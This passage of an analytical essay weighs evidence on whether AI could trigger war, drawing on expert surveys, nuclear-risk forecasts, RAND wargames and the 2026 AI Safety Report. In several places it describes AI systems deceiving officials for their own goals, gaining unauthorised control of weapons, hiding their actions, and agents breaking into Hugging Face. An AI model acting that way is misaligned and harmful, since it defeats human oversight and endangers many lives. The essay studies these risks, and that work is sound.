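The ship and the school fit an argument made by Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin, who works on cyber security at Stanford. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), they contend that today's systems could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying the blind spots in human thinking, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis. Their argument doesn't require a person or an AI to want a war, so it avoids the weakest premise in Musk's scenario, that starting one would serve an AI's goals.

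Blind spots matter because the person who receives a machine's answer already has beliefs. Slovic is known for research on "psychic numbing", in which people's concern fails to grow with the number of lives at stake. A leader who feels little difference between a thousand deaths and a million might too readily accept a forceful option that looks tidy on a screen.

AI could overload the staff who check intelligence reports, letting more errors through even if it is as accurate as people. Suppose an office produces 100 reports a day, 1% of them false, and has enough staff to check 50. One report a day is false on average, and an average of 0.5 false reports a day get through unchecked. Now suppose AI lets the office produce 1,000 reports a day with the same error rate and the same staff. Ten are false on average, and because staff can check only 5% of the reports, 9.5 false ones get through.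 Ten times as many reports therefore lead to 19 times as many unchecked errors.

Staff in real offices look hardest at the reports that could lead to an attack rather than checking at random, and this may be how officials caught the error about the ship. AI could also do some of the checking, or raise accuracy enough to make up for the greater number of reports.

Speed can also either lower or raise the risk of war. A leader who gets a good summary in one minute instead of thirty has 29 more minutes to think or make calls. Admiral Bradley of US Special Operations Command said that faster intelligence work with AI let his forces carry out missions that would have been impossible a few years ago, Defense One reported. But rivals also get faster, and if each side expects the other to act within minutes, both may use the time AI saves to act sooner.

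Slovic and Lin have good reason to say that a catastrophe wouldn't require superintelligence or malice. A training scenario on the wrong computer was enough to cause the false alarm of 1979. It is harder to show that AI makes nuclear war likely, because both 2026 cases involved conventional forces. Nuclear forces have more safeguards and less need to hurry, except during a few minutes of real emergency.

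### Promises to keep humans in control

At least four of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France did so together in 2022 and promised human control of, and involvement in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans need to control the decision itself. These statements rule out an automatic launch system like the one in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments.

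A promise that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons leaves a government free to let AI detect launches, sort intelligence and rank the options, provided that a person gives the order. The 2022 promise also covers the work of informing that decision, but the three governments did not define how much human involvement is enough, so an officer who spends ten seconds approving a machine's assessment could satisfy it.

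There are also no inspectors to check that governments keep these promises, and states keep their nuclear command systems secret, so a government could break one without anybody outside knowing. A new government can also change its predecessor's policy. As the three senators complained, the Trump administration has revoked National Security Memorandum 25, Biden's order on AI in national security. The framework that accompanied it barred agencies from using AI to take humans out of nuclear decisions. The revocation shows how quickly a written safeguard can be removed, though it doesn't prove that American nuclear policy has changed.

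Even a promise that every state kept would not solve the problem of false information. Humans were in control on the *Gettysburg* and in the offices that planned the boarding of the Chinese ship, and a president who believed a false warning would be in control too. None of these pledges covers conventional operations, such as boarding a ship, which could start the crisis in which a leader has to make that decision.

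## Surveys, forecasts and expert assessments

No published survey seems to ask experts how likely an AI system is to start a war by deceiving people. Researchers have asked about parts of the scenario separately, such as false information, human extinction and nuclear war. The answers are opinions about events that have mostly never happened, so they are weaker evidence than a good experiment or a well-documented incident.

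### What worries AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. The researchers asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, came top, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Manipulation of large-scale trends in public opinion came second, at 79%.

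Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show whether respondents worried about something because it was likely or because it would be terrible. A researcher who expected deepfakes to be a constant nuisance but never to cause a war could honestly have chosen "extreme". The question also did not specify whether a person or an AI system would be doing the deceiving.

Another part of the survey is more relevant to AI-initiated deception. About 650 respondents judged what at least some of the leading AI systems would be like in 2043. Of these, 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, as Musk's imaginary investor does and as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. Taking actions to gain power was the only one of eleven traits that the median respondent rated as less likely than not.

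The newest comparable survey is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They placed false information among the five risks likely to do the most severe harm in the next five years, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power. This study and the 2023 survey can't show whether concern has grown, because they used different experts, lists of risks and time periods.

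The Delphi experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current trends continue. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* explains that a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. This definition covers very different events. For example, the false tweet about the White House in 2013 briefly wiped more than $100 billion off American share prices without hurting anyone.

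### Extinction and the wording of questions

Grace and colleagues' best-known result comes from asking 1,321 researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

Another 661 researchers answered a nearly identical question that named a cause, the inability of humans to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%. AI advances could also lead to extinction in other ways, so extinction from this one cause can't be more likely than extinction from any AI-related cause. Each researcher saw only one version, so no one gave contradictory answers, but naming a cause seems to have made extinction feel more likely. A detailed story about AI starting a war can likewise seem more probable than it is.

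Wording can have far larger effects. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question gave the odds of some other unlikely events for comparison.

Who answers matters too. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. Suppose that 30% of everyone contacted was very worried about AI, and that worried people were twice as likely to reply. They would then make up 46% of the respondents:

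(0.3 × 2) / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.46

The effect can be stronger at a public event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* describes a survey in which an audience at Harvard answered an adapted version of the first extinction question. Before the event began, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are probably already more worried than most. The question was also worded slightly differently, and the survey took place more than two years later, after a great deal of progress in AI.

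Researchers' forecasts of that progress can change quickly. In a similar survey in 2022, their combined estimate was a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A year later, the date had moved to 2047. If the researchers were still underestimating how soon AI would be able to deceive officials or enter guarded networks, their other estimates may be too low. But whether a war follows also depends on what governments do, and expertise in AI is little help in predicting that.

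### Forecasts of nuclear war

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a spring 2024 survey of experts, "superforecasters" and members of the American public. Participants estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. Most of the experts had worked on nuclear weapons policy for at least five years, and the superforecasters had outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

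| Group | Respondents | Median forecast | Range of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

Those who gave high estimates cited disinformation and misunderstanding among their reasons, but also tension between nuclear powers, new weapons and the decline of arms control.

The nearest thing to a forecast of what Musk feared is one of the survey's narrower questions, about an "inadvertent" nuclear detonation, in which the attacker launches because it wrongly believes it is already under attack. The median expert gave this a 1.3% chance before 2030, and the median superforecaster 0.1%. These estimates include mistakes caused by faulty sensors as well as forged warnings, but exclude wars that begin with a lie and never go nuclear.

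In a follow-up survey that summer, Williams and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters about a possible agreement between the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The five countries would develop a way to assess AI in their nuclear command and communication systems, and would temporarily stop using high-risk models there. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 20% (from 5% to 4%, for example), while the median superforecaster expected a cut of only 7%. Nobody in either group thought the agreement would increase the risk, but the median expert gave it a 20% chance of happening.

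These figures measure only part of AI's contribution to nuclear danger. The agreement applies mostly to AI error and escalatory advice. It might not remove all the risk from AI inside command systems, and it would do nothing about a deepfake sent from outside or a chatbot used by an ordinary naval command.

Both groups expected more from a secure network through which the leaders of all nuclear-armed states could talk in a crisis. The median expert thought it would cut the risk by 25%, and the median superforecaster by 15%. This fits the historical cases, in which a telephone call often ended the alarm. Some respondents objected that governments might ignore the network or use it to spread misinformation.

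Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* gives a much rougher estimate, that systems built for limited tasks make a nuclear war in the next 30 years about 30% more likely. This is a relative increase, so a 5% risk without those systems would become 6.5%, not 35%. The figure is a guess, which the author presented as a personal view in a sketch for future research.

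Forecasters with excellent records can disagree greatly about nuclear war. In March 2022, eight of them estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon detonated over London. The Carnegie Endowment reported that their estimates ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a four-million-fold difference.

There is also no good way to find out which group was right. Most of the evidence that some people forecast better than others comes from questions that were settled within six months and had many similar past events to learn from. There is no base rate for wars started by AI. If 2045 arrives without a nuclear catastrophe, that will barely favour either group, because the superforecasters gave that outcome a 99% chance and the experts gave it 95%.

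### The question nobody has asked

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2022) collects predictions by professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus about AI in nuclear command, tension between the United States and China, and the use of nuclear weapons. But predicting that AI will enter command systems and that somebody will use a nuclear weapon is not the same as predicting that the first will cause the second.

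A better model is a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the nuclear study, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked forecasters for many of their estimates under specific assumptions about how fast AI would progress. Comparing the answers partly shows how much risk they think rapid progress would add. Researchers could study deception the same way by asking for the chance of a war between two rivals, first under current conditions and then assuming AI agents can impersonate any official.

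A forecasting question about Musk's exact scenario would need to specify that no person had asked for the deception and define how many deaths would count as a war. It would still be difficult to score, because judges would have to decide whether the war would have happened without the deception, and historians have not settled that even for Iraq in 2003.

It would also be hard to find the right people to ask, because few know both AI systems and military command procedures well. Grace and colleagues' respondents know how AI systems behave but may never have seen how a command post checks a message. Williams and colleagues' nuclear experts probably understand those checks but may know little about how AI systems behave.

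Those few may have chosen their field because the danger worried them, and some depend on grants to study it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that funders including the US Department of Defense, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy have put millions of dollars into research on AI and nuclear war. That is a reason to examine the work carefully, but not to dismiss it. Open Philanthropy also paid for the nuclear survey in which superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at only 1%.

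### Starting a war and ending humanity

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, distrusted numerical estimates of extinction risk. In May 2025 they instead tried to work out how an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, diseases or chemicals that heat the planet, without considering whether it would have that goal.

Their nuclear scenario, as described in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, could begin in three ways. A government might give AI a part in its nuclear decisions, or an AI might gain control of those decisions without permission. An AI might also deceive the people in charge, which is close to Musk's warning. It could use "soft" disinformation, such as messages about an enemy that persuade leaders a strike is necessary, or "hard" disinformation, such as false technical data or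 signals.

RAND could not find a plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, explained why in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The result would be "cataclysmic", but some people would probably survive.

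This finding is sometimes reassuring about extinction and never about war. The researchers thought an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

Musk's trading system would need much less. Its goal is profit, so it need not aim at extinction, and its plan assumes that people will still be there to run the stock market. It doesn't need to control weapons if it can deceive an armed force. The ability to persuade and deceive is the only requirement the two plans share. Someone can therefore accept RAND's conclusion and still think that an AI might start a war that killed millions.

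Zachary Burdette and other RAND researchers considered war itself in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. They thought AI might shift the balance of power, give states a motive for preventive war, make aggression look less damaging to the aggressor, or cause upheaval at home that leaders try to deflect by attacking another country. It might also take unintended military action, or give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

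They judged all six pathways unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage attack, and institutions and human oversight provide further protection. The last two pathways cover AI error, escalatory advice and loss of control. They do not list an AI that deliberately deceives a government as a separate danger. Their reasons for optimism would still apply to it, except that human oversight offers less protection when the AI is trying to fool the humans.

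### The International AI Safety Report

The broadest expert assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published on 3 February 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, more than 100 experts wrote the report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and its advisory panel included nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report summarises evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations.

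According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the experts class manipulation as malicious use, meaning misuse of AI by people, and possible loss of control as a malfunction. Musk's scenario fits both categories, because the system escapes its owner's control and then manipulates people. This may be one reason so little research addresses it directly.

The experts write that researchers have a limited understanding of how manipulation works and don't know whether AI is as good at creating false beliefs as true ones. They want more studies under realistic conditions, which are hard to run ethically. They also say researchers' concern has shifted from mass-produced misleading content towards subtler influence, such as flattery and emotional exploitation by chatbots that people use every day. An official who consults the same assistant for months might be more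 exposed to such influence than to a single forged video.

Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI systems have become better at working autonomously and that the risk of losing control of them remains. The experts finished the report five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so they could not consider the most relevant incident so far.

### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, agreed that he and his colleagues really believed AI could kill everyone, and put the probability at over 10%. In the Intercept feature *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) quoted both men to argue that the industry and the press are fixated on the wrong danger.

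Hubinger's figure is not very unusual among researchers. In the 2023 survey, between 41% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave extinction or a similar disaster a probability of at least 10%. But his figure is one person's judgement, and Biddle reports it without a date, so it should not be combined with Coxon's deadline to forecast a 10% chance by 2030.

Biddle objects that nobody has explained how a language model would kill everyone. He compares the summer's break-ins to a test in which people launch a guided missile and it veers off course, and he rejects the idea that the break-ins showed AI systems acquiring bad intentions. But he argues that the false report about a Chinese ship showed that an ordinary chatbot, used by a military analyst, could bring two nuclear powers close to war.

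Biddle is right that the ship incident, if CNN's sources are accurate, is much firmer evidence about war than anyone's estimate of extinction. But he also writes that it "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species", and he gives as little detail to support this as the doomsday scenarios he criticises. The boarding would have had to lead to a war, the war to become nuclear, and the nuclear war to kill everyone. RAND found no plausible way for a nuclear war to do that.

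His missile comparison also doesn't rule out unintended harm. A missile that flies off course can kill people nobody meant to kill, and the trading system Musk described could start a war without malice.

The evidence is mixed on whether talk of extinction takes attention from military AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a similar complaint from other critics, that speculation about the future distracts from AI's present effects on discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. But many outlets covered the ship, and three senior senators asked for an investigation within days, although according to Biddle's headline "No One Seems to Care" about it.

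His case on legislation is stronger. The proposals he mentions, an emergency "kill switch" and a halt to AI development, mainly address the fear of rogue systems. A kill switch would not have recalled a false intelligence report already circulating among commanders, and a rule requiring analysts to trace every claim to its source would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face.
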